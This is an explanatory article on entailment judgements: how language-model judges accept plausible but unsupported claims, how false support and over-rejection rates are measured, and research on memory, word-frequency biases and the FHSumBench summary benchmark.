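# Why language models accept unsupported claims in entailment judgements, and how reliable those judgements are

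## What an entailment judgement is, and what makes a claim unsupported

An entailment judgement is a decision about whether one text, if true, establishes a second. Researchers call the first text the premise and the second the hypothesis, though fact checkers usually call the second a claim. People make these judgements whenever they check a summary against an article, a footnote against the sentence that relies on it, or a reading of a contract against its clauses. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now do much of this checking, and a model used this way is called a judge. These models repeatedly accept claims that add something plausible that the premise never established.

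In a made-up example, the premise is "Maria flew to Oslo on Monday for a conference" and the hypothesis is "Maria attended a medical conference in Oslo". A hurried reader would probably accept the hypothesis because both sentences mention Maria, Oslo and a conference. The premise directly supports only her trip to Oslo and its purpose. The conference was likely in Oslo, but she could have flown there for one an hour's drive away. She likely attended, but she could have fallen ill or the organisers could have cancelled. Nothing in the premise supports the word "medical", because it doesn't mention the conference's subject. The hypothesis is true only if every part of it is true, so one unsupported part makes the whole hypothesis unsupported.

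Published examples involve equally small steps from text to claim. In the instructions for one experiment in *Hey, guess what* (2026), the statement that Mary invited Linda to her party entails that Mary is having a party, but not that Linda accepts. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) reports that a model, given a sentence in which a sales associate accuses a girl of stealing, wrongly took the theft as fact.

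### Three labels, or two

Most datasets use three labels. *Entailment* means that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is true, *contradiction* means that it must be false, and *neutral* means that the premise neither establishes the hypothesis nor rules it out. The task is now called natural language inference. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, defines it as sorting cases into these three categories, and adds that the right label depends on world knowledge as well as on the meanings of words.

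*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) defines the three labels using S for the premises, H for the hypothesis and ⊨ for "entails". The label is entailment if S ⊨ H, contradiction if S ⊨ ¬H, and neutral if neither holds. Negating the hypothesis therefore swaps entailment with contradiction and leaves neutral unchanged. For example, "Maria did not attend a medical conference in Oslo" is neutral, just like the original hypothesis. A pair is neutral if the hypothesis and its negation could each be true given the premise. The paper also warns against a model answering "unknown" because it is unsure when the premises settle the question, which is a mistake even if it looks cautious.

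The neutral label also covers two kinds of pair, according to *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026): those where the premise is irrelevant to the hypothesis, and those where it is relevant but insufficient. Given Maria's flight, "Reykjavik has a new mayor" is an example of the first kind. The claim about the medical conference is an example of the second, the only kind likely to be mistaken for entailment.

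The third label is older than the contests that made the task popular. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) traces it to FraCaS, a suite of about 350 problems that linguists wrote by hand in the mid-1990s, with the answers yes, no and don't know. The textual entailment challenges, which began in 2005 under the PASCAL research network, at first used only true and false. Their organisers wanted one generic task that would serve many applications. For instance, a program looking for what Peugeot manufactures should recognise that a sentence about a visit to Peugeot's car factory entails that Peugeot manufactures cars. *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues, 2008) describes the introduction of three labels to the main contest in 2008. One of its examples resembles the one about Maria's conference.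 The text says that a tornado hit a boy scout camp and killed four people, the hypothesis says that it killed four boy scouts, and the label is "unknown". The organisers discarded pairs on which annotators disagreed, and noted that the disagreement often arose because one annotator had missed extra information in the hypothesis, so people make this error too.

The task reached its present scale with the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a set of 570,152 sentence pairs introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Workers read a photograph's caption without seeing the photograph, then wrote one caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave "Some puppies are running to catch a stick"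 as an example of one that might be true. These captions form the neutral class, which is therefore full of plausible additions. When several people labelled the same pair, they also agreed least on this class, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.60, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

The two-label version merges neutral and contradiction into "not entailed". That suits many purposes, since an editor checking whether a source supports a sentence may not care why it doesn't. But the merged label hides which kind of unsupported claim a judge wrongly accepts, and the judge's error rate can change with the mix of the two kinds. The 2008 test set was 50% entailment, 35% unknown (neutral) and 15% contradiction. On 1,000 such pairs, a judge that rejected every contradiction but accepted 40% of the neutral hypotheses would wrongly accept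 140 of the 500 pairs that lack entailment, or 28%. On a set with as many contradictions as neutral pairs, like SNLI, the same judge would wrongly accept 20% of them.

Real models can be this lopsided. Wang and colleagues tested five models on clauses from non-disclosure agreements. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a plain prompt, neutral pairs that the model labelled as entailment made up 20.3% of all items, while contradictions that it labelled as entailment made up 0.3%. Neutral pairs outnumber contradictions by about six to one in the reported label counts, which is far too little to explain the gap. A two-label score would have combined both kinds of error.

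### Strict and reader-based entailment

All of this leans on the word "must", and researchers disagree about how hard to press it.

On the strict definition, a premise P entails a hypothesis H if P and the negation of H cannot both be true in any possible situation. Wang and colleagues write this as "P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable". A single counterexample, meaning a coherent story in which the premise holds and the hypothesis fails, is enough to show that P does not entail H. One such story is that Maria lands in Oslo, learns that the organisers have cancelled, and flies home. The story cannot change the meanings of words, so "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight", an example from *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026).

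The looser definition comes from Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). They counted a hypothesis as entailed if its meaning can be inferred from the text "as would typically be interpreted by people", with ordinary background knowledge allowed. The following year's guidelines, which Poliak reprints, told annotators to judge whether a typical reader would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. From the start, annotators had two instructions that could conflict. They had to answer "false" if any part of the hypothesis could not be inferred, but "true" if the inference was very probable. For example, one text mentioned a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis was that he died in 1993. The organisers marked the pair true, though they pointed out that he might have lived until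 1994.

By that standard, Maria's attendance and the location are both entailed, because most people who fly to a city for a conference do attend it there. "Medical" is unsupported even by that standard. If the premise had called her a cardiologist, the conference would probably be medical, and a typical reader might assume so without noticing. "Medical" would then nearly be entailed under the reader-based definition, but it would still be unsupported under the strict one, since cardiologists sometimes go to conferences about other things. The strict definition rules out a claim if any counterexample exists, while the looser one depends on how probable the counterexamples are. Plausible additions are claims for which counterexamples exist but are improbable.

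The Stanford NLP Group's *Explanation of Sentence Classification* accommodates both standards by dividing pairs labelled "true" into two groups. A pair is *Entailed* if there is no reasonable world in which the text is true and the hypothesis false, and *Implied* otherwise. Hypotheses drawn from a quotation were often classed as *Implied*, because the person quoted could be wrong.

*Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) gives counterexamples to both the strict and the reader-based definitions. Under the strict definition, "There are Algerians in Paris" does not entail "There are Algerians in France", because Paris could have belonged to another country. The same definition also implies that every premise entails any sentence that cannot be false, such as "El Paso is or is not the capital of Texas". The counterexample to the reader-based definition is a text saying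 that John entered a raffle with a million tickets. Any reader would rightly infer that he most probably lost, so the definition counts "John lost" as entailed, even though the text leaves open who won. The paper instead proposes that a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring the hypothesis itself, not just that it is probably true, given the background knowledge of a particular group of readers.

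The raffle argument is hard to refute. If odds of 999,999 in a million do not amount to support, then plausibility alone never does, and an added detail needs some other justification. The proposal leaves open which assumptions a reader may add, and people who work with contracts or medical notes answer that question differently.

Christopher Manning argued for the looser standard in 2006. He held that the test should be what careful, moderately informed people would happily infer, and that semanticists should not decide. Arkoudas and Batzoglou, who cite his argument, call the resulting practice "entailment by democracy". They accept that it suits the study of how people use language, but object that it cannot show that an inference is correct, because people share systematic errors and a model could score well by copying them. Their objection seems decisive for checking sources.

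The choice of definition changes many labels. When Wang and colleagues applied the strict definition to 400 examples from an existing contract dataset, 71 went from entailment to neutral and 14 went the other way. The choice also changes the task a model is given. A prompt in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) defines entailment as "most likely true given the premise". Under the prompt in *LLMs Struggle with NLI for Perfect Aspect* (2025), the model should answer "entailment" if common sense yields the hypothesis and "non-entailment" if the premise does not guarantee it. Maria's attendance meets both conditions, so a model that answers "entailment" follows one instruction and breaks the other. It would be unfair to count that as the same error as accepting "medical".

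### Support and truth

An unsupported claim is a hypothesis, or part of one, that the premise does not establish. It may still be true. Suppose that Maria in fact flew on Tuesday, attended a cardiology congress in Oslo and gave no talk there. The following four hypotheses are judged against the original premise.

| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the premise** | Maria flew to Oslo. | Maria flew to Oslo on Monday. |
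| **Not supported by the premise** | Maria attended a medical conference in Oslo. | Maria gave a talk at the conference. |

A judge should accept the whole top row, including the false sentence about Monday, where the fault lies with the source. It should reject the whole bottom row. The true but unsupported sentence causes the most trouble, because every check except comparison with the article confirms it. Maria's colleagues would confirm the medical conference, and a web search would turn it up. But a summary that includes it misreports the article, and a reader who follows the citation will not find the fact there. The premise also gives a judge no way to tell this sentence from the false one beside it, so a judge that accepts the conference because it sounds right has no reason to reject the talk.

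The later entailment contests had a rule for this. NIST, the American standards institute, had taken over the series, and its guidelines, *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), let annotators combine the text with background knowledge but not rely on that knowledge alone to establish the hypothesis. In one example, the text says that a trial "is expected to start on December 16", and the hypothesis is that the novelist Orhan Pamuk went to court on that day in 2005. Other documents in the collection confirmed that the trial did start then, but the label is still no entailment because trial dates can slip. The case is like the example of Maria's attendance, and the label is the strict one even though the contest used a reader-based definition.

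Models can distinguish support from truth when the premise is clearly unrelated to the hypothesis. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports an experiment that replaced the premise in 279 mathematical pairs with one unrelated truth, "Right adjoints preserve limits". Four models labelled essentially every hypothesis neutral, which the paper counts as correct. In strict logic a theorem follows from any premise, as in the El Paso problem, but that answer doesn't help someone checking a source. This test is easier than the Maria example, where the premise is about Maria, Oslo and a conference, and its overlap with the hypothesis makes the addition hard to see.

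### Four outcomes and two error rates

A judge that answers only "supported" or "unsupported" can be right in two ways and wrong in two.

| | Judge answers "supported" | Judge answers "unsupported" |
|---|---|---|
| **Premise supports the hypothesis** | correct acceptance | over-rejection |
| **Premise does not support it** | false support | correct rejection |

Each error has its own rate, and each rate has its own denominator:

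- false support rate = false supports ÷ all unsupported hypotheses
- over-rejection rate = over-rejections ÷ all supported hypotheses

Suppose a judge checks 200 claims, of which the sources support 150. It accepts 144 of those and rejects 6, so its over-rejection rate is 6/150, or 4%. It also accepts 20 of the 50 unsupported claims, a false support rate of 40%. Its accuracy is 174/200, or 87%, which looks good despite the high false support rate. A judge that always answered "supported" would be 75% accurate on the same claims, with a false support rate of 100% and an over-rejection rate of zero. One that always answered "unsupported" would have a false support rate of zero and an over-rejection rate of 100%, so neither rate means much without the other.

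The chance that an accepted claim is unsupported depends on the share of supported claims in the batch as well as on the two rates. In the example, the judge accepted 164 claims, of which 20, or about 12%, were unsupported. If the sources had supported only 50 of the 200 claims, a judge with the same two rates would have accepted 48 supported claims and 60 unsupported ones, so more than half of the claims it accepted would have been unsupported.

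Published tables often use yet another denominator. Wang and colleagues report 20.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a share of all items, including supported ones, so the model's false support rate on those contracts was higher.

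## How remembered facts and word frequency override the premise

A judge's false support rate doesn't show why it makes errors. A judge that accepts "Maria attended a medical conference in Oslo" may have compared the claim with the premise and missed the added word, or it may have answered from the claim alone. Researchers can distinguish these two causes by removing the premise, or replacing it with one that supports no part of the claim, and checking whether the answers change.

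### Guessing the label without the premise

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural classifier on only the hypotheses and labels from ten entailment datasets, then tested it on new hypotheses from the same datasets. If the labels depended on the premises, the classifier could do little better than always giving the most common label. On SNLI, the corpus of photograph captions, the classifier was right 69% of the time, while the most common label is right 34% of the time. On MultiNLI, a successor that draws its premises from fiction, letters and telephone calls among other sources, the classifier scored about 55%, compared with 35% for the most common label. The classifier beat the most common label on six of the ten datasets.

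Single words give many of the labels away. For each word w and label l, Poliak and colleagues divided the number of times the word appeared under that label by the number of times it appeared at all:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) ÷ count(w)

In SNLI, "Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in contradictions. "Sleeping" appeared 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. Most captions describe people doing things, so a worker who needed a false caption could write that the people were sleeping. The words most typical of the neutral label include "tall" (93%), "competition" (88%), "birthday" (85%) and "because" (83%). Workers who had to write something that might be true added plausible details, such as a person's height, an occasion or a motive.

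*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), which reports the same discovery, gives a good example. The caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, and the neutral hypothesis is that she is selling them to help provide for her family. A model that has learned to associate motives with the neutral label will get this right without checking whether the caption mentions a family. It will look strict about plausible additions, but this depends on how SNLI's workers phrased them, and it could easily accept an addition phrased in another style.

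Recent papers still report these cues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that ELECTRA-Small, a small language model, scores 89.4% on SNLI with the premises and 61.6% without them. Having language models write the hypotheses doesn't help much either. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), classifiers trained only on hypotheses from language models did much better on hypotheses from other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that the models leave similar cues.

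A large language model usually does the task without training on the dataset, so it has less opportunity to learn these quirks. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (*Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, 2026) tested whether such models use the cues anyway. They deleted every noun from the premises and hypotheses, which makes many items impossible for people to label, and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each of eight models kept. The seven models that answered directly kept 36–70% on MultiNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models.

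One explanation is that the models had memorised MultiNLI, which is old and widely copied. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new pairs, which the models could not have seen, from Wikipedia text dated after 1 September 2026. Some followed MultiNLI's writing instructions, while others avoided its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. With the nouns deleted, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style pairs than on the others. That advantage reversed when the researchers instead deleted the function words that carry the cues. One of the eight models, Grok 4.7, reasons before it answers. On the old datasets, it kept about as much of its accuracy on ANLI (38%) as on MultiNLI (43%), based on only 400 items per dataset.

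A model can also do well without the premise if it already knows the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that models also still do well on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions without the usual cues, when words are removed, because they can answer many of the questions from biomedical knowledge. Poliak and colleagues had noticed something similar in 2018. Their classifier could tell, without any context, that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. They were reluctant to call this a mistake, since knowledge of the world is part of understanding language, but it is a mistake when the task is to check a claim against a source.

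### Sorting hypotheses by what the model remembers

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, used the hypothesis-only idea to test the effect of memory. They proposed that a model is more likely to answer "entailment", whatever the premise, when its training text has led it to treat the hypothesis as true. They called such hypotheses *attested* and the tendency *attestation bias*. They tested Meta's LLaMA-65B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and Google's PaLM-540B.

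The main dataset was the directional part of Levy/Holt, which contains short sentence pairs where the entailment holds in only one direction. For example, "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", but owning a company does not entail having bought it. Each sentence has a single predicate, a phrase relating two things, and both sentences in a pair name the same two things. The test set has 1,784 pairs, half of them entailed. Each prompt contained four worked examples and offered the usual three labels. The researchers merged the neutral and contradiction labels.

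They first showed the model each hypothesis alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. The prompt included three worked examples: Google bought YouTube (true), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio likes oak trees (unknown), and the sun rises from the west (false). A hypothesis counted as attested if the model answered "true". This is only an indirect measure of whether the training text supported the hypothesis, since nobody could search that text for all three models, and some "true" answers were probably guesses.

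Next, they replaced the premise's predicate with a random one that suited the types of thing in the sentence. For example, a premise about a medicine and a disease got another predicate that relates medicines to diseases. In one pair, the original premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas", which entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", became "George Bush resided in Texas", while the hypothesis stayed the same. The swap removes the premise's support for the hypothesis but doesn't affect the model's memory of the hypothesis. Every "entailment" answer to an altered pair therefore counts as false support, and the share of such answers is the false support rate.

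With random premises, GPT-3.5 accepted 41.3% of attested hypotheses and 18.8% of unattested ones, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA-65B and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. With the original premises, GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for 77.6% of attested hypotheses and 63.6% of unattested ones, but that comparison proves little, because attested hypotheses might also be entailed more often. Using random premises removes most of this problem.

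LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, which means trained to predict ordinary text. GPT-3.5 had also been trained to follow instructions and to please human raters. Because all three show the bias, McKenna and colleagues conclude that it comes from pretraining. That seems right, but later training might still be able to remove it.

When the researchers inspected the random premises, they found that 9.6% entailed their hypotheses by accident and another 3.8% were undecided. Suppose that GPT-3.5 accepted all of the accidental entailments. If these were spread evenly across attested and unattested hypotheses, its real false support rates were about 35% and 10%, a larger ratio than the published 2.2. If they all involved attested hypotheses, and half of the hypotheses were attested, the rates were about 27% and 19%. The second case is extreme, but accidental entailments probably do favour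 attested hypotheses somewhat, since bland general statements are both easier to entail and more likely to be attested. The bias remains in both cases, but 2.2 is a rough figure.

Telling the model to disregard whether statements were true barely helped. McKenna and colleagues added a note to GPT-3.5's prompt saying that the statements were hypothetical and ending "Ignore the veracity of these statements." The false support rate fell from 41.3% to 39.0% for attested hypotheses, and from 18.8% to 17.6% for the rest. The ratio between the two rates stayed at 2.2, so GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" slightly less often overall but relied on memory as much as before.

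The experiment measures neglect of the premise, which is a cruder fault than accepting an addition to a related premise. Residing in Texas has little to do with being a politician there, so a model that answers yes has hardly used the premise. A checker more often has to judge a case where the premise is "Marie Curie travelled to Brussels in 1911 for a conference" and the hypothesis is that she went there for a physics conference. The hypothesis is true, and the model's training data probably mentions the trip many times. The premise supports everything except "physics", and a model could process it carefully and still add that word from memory. Attestation bias probably plays some part in such errors, but the results with random premises don't show how large that part is. They also have little bearing on the Maria example, because the model has no remembered facts about her.

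### Changing the names

Attested hypotheses may differ from the others in ways unrelated to memory, such as using simpler words. McKenna and colleagues therefore ran another test, in which they kept each pair's predicates and changed the names. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", just as "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith apples" entails "Helsinki exports Granny Smith apples". But Helsinki's apple exports are unlikely to appear in any model's training data. If a model judges the predicates, its answers should stay the same, but if it relies on memory, it should accept fewer of the entailed pairs.

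The table shows recall, the percentage of entailed pairs that the model labelled as entailed. It equals 100 minus the over-rejection rate.

| Names in the pair | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
| Placeholders, such as "location X" | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| Rare real names | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| Common real names | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

With common names, GPT-3.5's recall fell from 92.3 to 55.3, so it wrongly rejected about 45% of true entailments, up from about 8%, although the logic of the pairs had not changed. Its precision, the share of its "entailment" answers that were correct, rose slightly, so a general reluctance to accept odd sentences could explain part of the fall in recall.

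Common names hurt performance more than rare ones in all three models. McKenna and colleagues infer that the models use names to retrieve facts memorized from their training text. A common name retrieves many facts, none of which match the new sentence, while a rare name retrieves few. This explanation fits the results well, but the experiment didn't examine the models' internal workings.

The pattern is weaker on longer, more natural sentences. On the 800 test pairs of RTE-1, the dataset from the first textual entailment challenge, common names lowered GPT-3.5's recall from 96.5 to 80.5 but PaLM's only from 84.0 to 82.0. LLaMA's recall rose with rare names, from 52.5 to 60.5, which the researchers attributed to noise because the dataset was too hard for the model.

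Memory also produces correct answers, which complicates choosing a judge. A judge tested on claims about famous people and companies may accept the supported ones partly because it has memorised those facts. It could then wrongly reject supported claims much more often when checking them against a firm's internal documents.

### Where memory and the right answer disagree

To measure how much these effects change a model's overall score, McKenna and colleagues sorted the original pairs into two groups. In the first group, the answer from memory matches the gold label because the hypothesis is either both attested and entailed, or neither. An example is the premise "Google bought YouTube" with the hypothesis "Google owns YouTube". In the second group, the answer from memory is wrong. Reversing the Google pair gives an example, because the hypothesis "Google bought YouTube" is attested but "Google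 owns YouTube" does not entail it.

The researchers scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUC. A model gives each answer a probability, and a user can choose how high the probability of "entailment" must be before accepting a claim. Raising this cut-off usually increases precision and lowers recall. Plotting precision against recall at every cut-off gives a curve, and the area under it measures how well the model ranks entailed pairs above the rest. A random ranking scores roughly the share of entailed pairs in the set, so they rescaled the area to make random ranking 0% and perfect ranking 100%. On a set in which half the pairs are entailed, an AUC of 74.6% becomes (74.6 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50), or 49.2%.

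| Normalised AUC (%) | Levy/Holt, memory agrees with label | Levy/Holt, memory opposes label | RTE-1, memory agrees with label | RTE-1, memory opposes label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 62.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 84.6 | 47.5 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 87.1 | 83.4 |

On Levy/Holt, GPT-3.5's score drops from 85.0, which is very good, to 10.8, which is barely better than chance. A model that used only memory would rank the second group backwards and score below zero. GPT-3.5's near-zero score therefore suggests that the premise does shift its judgements towards the right answer, but that memory shifts them about as strongly the other way. The drops are again smaller on RTE-1, where PaLM loses less than four points.

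The grouping relies on each model's own answers about truth, which could reflect quirks of the prompt. To check this, the researchers regrouped the Levy/Holt pairs by a majority vote of the three models. GPT-3.5's gap shrank from 74 points to 47, while the gaps for LLaMA and PaLM grew slightly. The size of GPT-3.5's gap therefore depends partly on the grouping method, but the gap remains large. Replacing names with placeholders also narrowed the gap in all three models, as expected if the models use names to recall facts.

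An appendix applies a lighter version of the test to GPT-4, then the strongest model available. GPT-4 did not provide probabilities, so the researchers used F1, which combines precision and recall. They used the other models' majority vote as a stand-in for GPT-4's memory. GPT-4 scored 85.1 where this stand-in matched the label and 67.6 where it did not. Always answering "entailment" would score 70.3 and 62.0 on the same groups, so GPT-4's advantage over that baseline fell from 14.8 points to 5.6. GPT-4 clearly still had the bias, but F1 and normalised AUC are too different to tell whether it was weaker than in the other models.

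### Common words and rare words

McKenna and colleagues found another bias, which doesn't depend on remembered facts. Models tend to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis has a more common predicate than the premise, which the researchers call *relative frequency bias*. For example, "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", but the reverse fails because a drink can contain alcohol without consisting chiefly of it, as whiskey does. "Contains" is also much more common than "consists chiefly of", so a model could judge both pairs correctly from the frequency of the predicates, regardless of their meaning.

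The rule often works because general words tend to be more common than specific ones, and a specific claim often entails a more general one. For example, anyone who sprints also runs. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, compared the frequencies of paired verbs from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. On average, the general verb in a pair, such as "talk", was about three times as frequent as the specific one, such as "whisper".

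To isolate the effect of word frequency, McKenna and colleagues returned to the random premises. They estimated how common each predicate was from Google's counts of phrases in text published between 1950 and 2019, and dropped the third of the pairs in which both predicates were roughly equally common. They also replaced the names with placeholders, which left only two attested hypotheses for GPT-3.5. The models then gave false support 1.6 times (LLaMA), 1.8 times (GPT-3.5) and 2.0 times (PaLM) as often when the hypothesis had the more common predicate as when it had the less common one. With the original names, the models gave more false support overall, but frequency made less difference. Perhaps the models use memory when they can, and otherwise attend more closely to the predicates.

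Accidental entailments are a bigger concern here than in the memory test, because a random premise is more likely to entail a hypothesis with a common, general predicate. Some of these "errors" may therefore be correct answers. The gaps on the original pairs, which don't have this problem, are smaller. When frequency favoured the wrong answer, normalised AUC on Levy/Holt fell by about 10 points with the names in place and about 16 with placeholders. GPT-4 also showed a modest effect, with an F1 score 7.9 points above an always-yes judge where frequency favoured the correct label and 3.0 points above it elsewhere.

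Frequency bias probably does little to explain why a judge accepts claims like the one about Maria's medical conference. Adding a detail usually makes a statement more specific and its wording rarer, so the bias should, if anything, make a judge reject the addition. The bias is a greater risk when a claim replaces a cautious verb with a common one. If the premise is "Maria was shortlisted for the job" and the hypothesis is "Maria got the job", a biased judge would lean towards accepting the hypothesis because "got" is far more common than "was shortlisted for", even though the premise leaves open whether she got the job.

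Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in four later models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). They split the Levy/Holt dataset by whether word frequency pointed to the right label. AUC, without the rescaling, was 8 to 14 points lower where frequency pointed to the wrong label. The largest model, Llama-3-70B, dropped from 84.3 to 70.6, so greater size did not prevent the problem.

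Further training on entailment pairs widened the gap to between 16 and 25 points. Llama-3-8B improved from 74.0 to 85.2 on pairs where word frequency pointed to the right answer, but only from 61.7 to 62.5 where it pointed to the wrong one. The model appears to have learned mostly to rely on frequency. An overall score would have shown a clear improvement, even though the model had barely improved on pairs like the one about Maria's job.

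The effect on ordinary text is less clear. In the entailed pairs of Levy/Holt, predicates in the hypothesis were more than twice as frequent as those in the premise. In MultiNLI and RTE the difference was only a few per cent, so relying on word frequency would help a model much less there.

### Newer models

The models in the 2023 experiments are now several generations old, but the same Edinburgh group still treats attestation bias as a current problem. In *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) exploit the bias by having a model rewrite the premise as alternatives that are already attested. In *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) report that models still make errors of this kind, and try to reduce them by training on pairs whose hypotheses are counterfactual but follow from their premises.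 Training on pairs of the same kind produced the wider frequency gaps described above, so this method may reduce attestation bias while increasing models' reliance on word frequency.

The best evidence about stronger models comes from a related task, grading an answer against a reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and asked thirteen models to grade by the reference supplied. Each question came with one answer that matched the reference and one that did not, so guessing would score 50%. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o scored 98.5% with the original references and 49.8% with wrong ones taken at random from other questions with the same type of answer.

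The largest losses came on answers that matched the wrong reference, which judges often rejected. This over-rejection is the opposite of the error in the random-premise test, but the cause looks the same. When the researchers used the judge's own mistaken answer as the wrong reference, so that reference and memory agreed, the loss nearly disappeared. Losses were also larger when the wrong reference named a famous person, and smaller for facts that change quickly, which are less settled in a model's memory. A judge that relies on memory will therefore tend to accept unsupported claims that match its memory and reject supported claims that contradict it.

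Changing the prompt helped in some cases and hurt in others. Firmer instructions cut GPT-4o's loss on one set of general questions from 37.3 points to 22.5. Asking it to reason step by step cut its loss on SciQ from 22.0 points to 17.8 when the wrong references were plausible, but raised it from 48.7 to 66.2 when they were random. The extra reasoning apparently led GPT-4o to disregard references that looked absurd.

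Models trained to reason did much better. With random references on SciQ, the ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points, while the reasoning version lost 13.8. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists as models become more capable. Their comparisons between small and large models of the same family support that conclusion, but GPT-5's results suggest otherwise. The crude form of the problem may be nearly gone from the strongest judges.

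That is less reassuring than it sounds for someone checking sources. Lee and colleagues studied only the grading of answers, and they caution that summaries and fact checking need separate tests. A wrong reference also openly contradicts what the model has memorized, which creates a conflict that a model can detect. If the premise about Marie Curie has "a conference" and the claim has "a physics conference", the premise contradicts neither the claim nor the memorized facts, so a model that handles the swapped references perfectly could still accept the added word "physics".

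## Tests that add true facts to a summary when the source does not state them

Researchers can test whether a judge would accept "physics" in the claim about Marie Curie's conference by taking a summary that its source supports, adding a true fact that the source doesn't state, and running the judge on the result. The judge should reject the edited summary if it compares it with the source, but it has no basis for doing so if it relies on facts it learned in training.

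### How FHSumBench works

Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, built the FHSumBench dataset from news summaries in two existing collections. They extracted the named people, places and organisations, looked up their descriptions in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and then added a description after a name. For example, one version of a summary that mentions Belfast adds "a city of the United Kingdom" after the name, and another adds a false description. The article contains neither phrase, so a judge that checks only for support should reject both versions. The additions average about five words, in summaries of about 26 words.

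The judge decides whether each summary is faithful, meaning the article supports all of it, and whether it is factual, meaning true in the world. These two verdicts together determine which of three classes the summary belongs to. The class names include "hallucination", the field's word for content that the source doesn't support.

| Summary | Faithful? | Factual? | Class | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
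| Unchanged | yes | yes | no hallucination | 425 |
| With a true addition | no | yes | factual hallucination | 501 |
| With a false addition | no | no | non-factual hallucination | 410 |

None of the 1,336 items is faithful but false, because the researchers took the news articles to be accurate.

### Scores on the three classes

With a plain prompt, GPT-4o had a macro F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. "Macro" means that every class counts equally, however many items it has. Qi and colleagues averaged precision and recall over the classes and combined the two averages:

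F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.4575 × 0.4650 ÷ 0.9225 = 0.46

The published figure of 46.5% for GPT-4o is too low. GPT-4o's recall, the share of each class that it labelled correctly, was 40.5% on true additions, 94.9% on false additions and 50.6% on unchanged summaries. These average 62.0%, but the published figure is their sum divided by four. The scoring software probably counted "faithful but false" as a fourth class, on which GPT-4o got zero because no summaries belonged to it. The figure for random guessing is a sum divided by three, so the fair comparison is 62% for GPT-4o against 32% for random guessing.

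Even 62% is a poor result, because a judge that knew whether each summary was true could average 67% without reading the article. It would get every unchanged summary and every false addition right, and every true addition wrong. A good average therefore doesn't show that a judge has used the source, and the score on true additions matters most.

| GPT-4o, % correct | True additions | False additions | Unchanged summaries |
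|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 40.5 | 94.9 | 50.6 |
| With worked examples | 47.1 | 88.5 | 47.8 |
| Reasoning step by step | 21.8 | 94.4 | 73.4 |
| With descriptions of the names supplied | 25.0 | 97.3 | 68.2 |
| Concurrent retrieval | 47.7 | 82.9 | 47.8 |
| Reflection retrieval | 43.9 | 82.9 | 65.4 |

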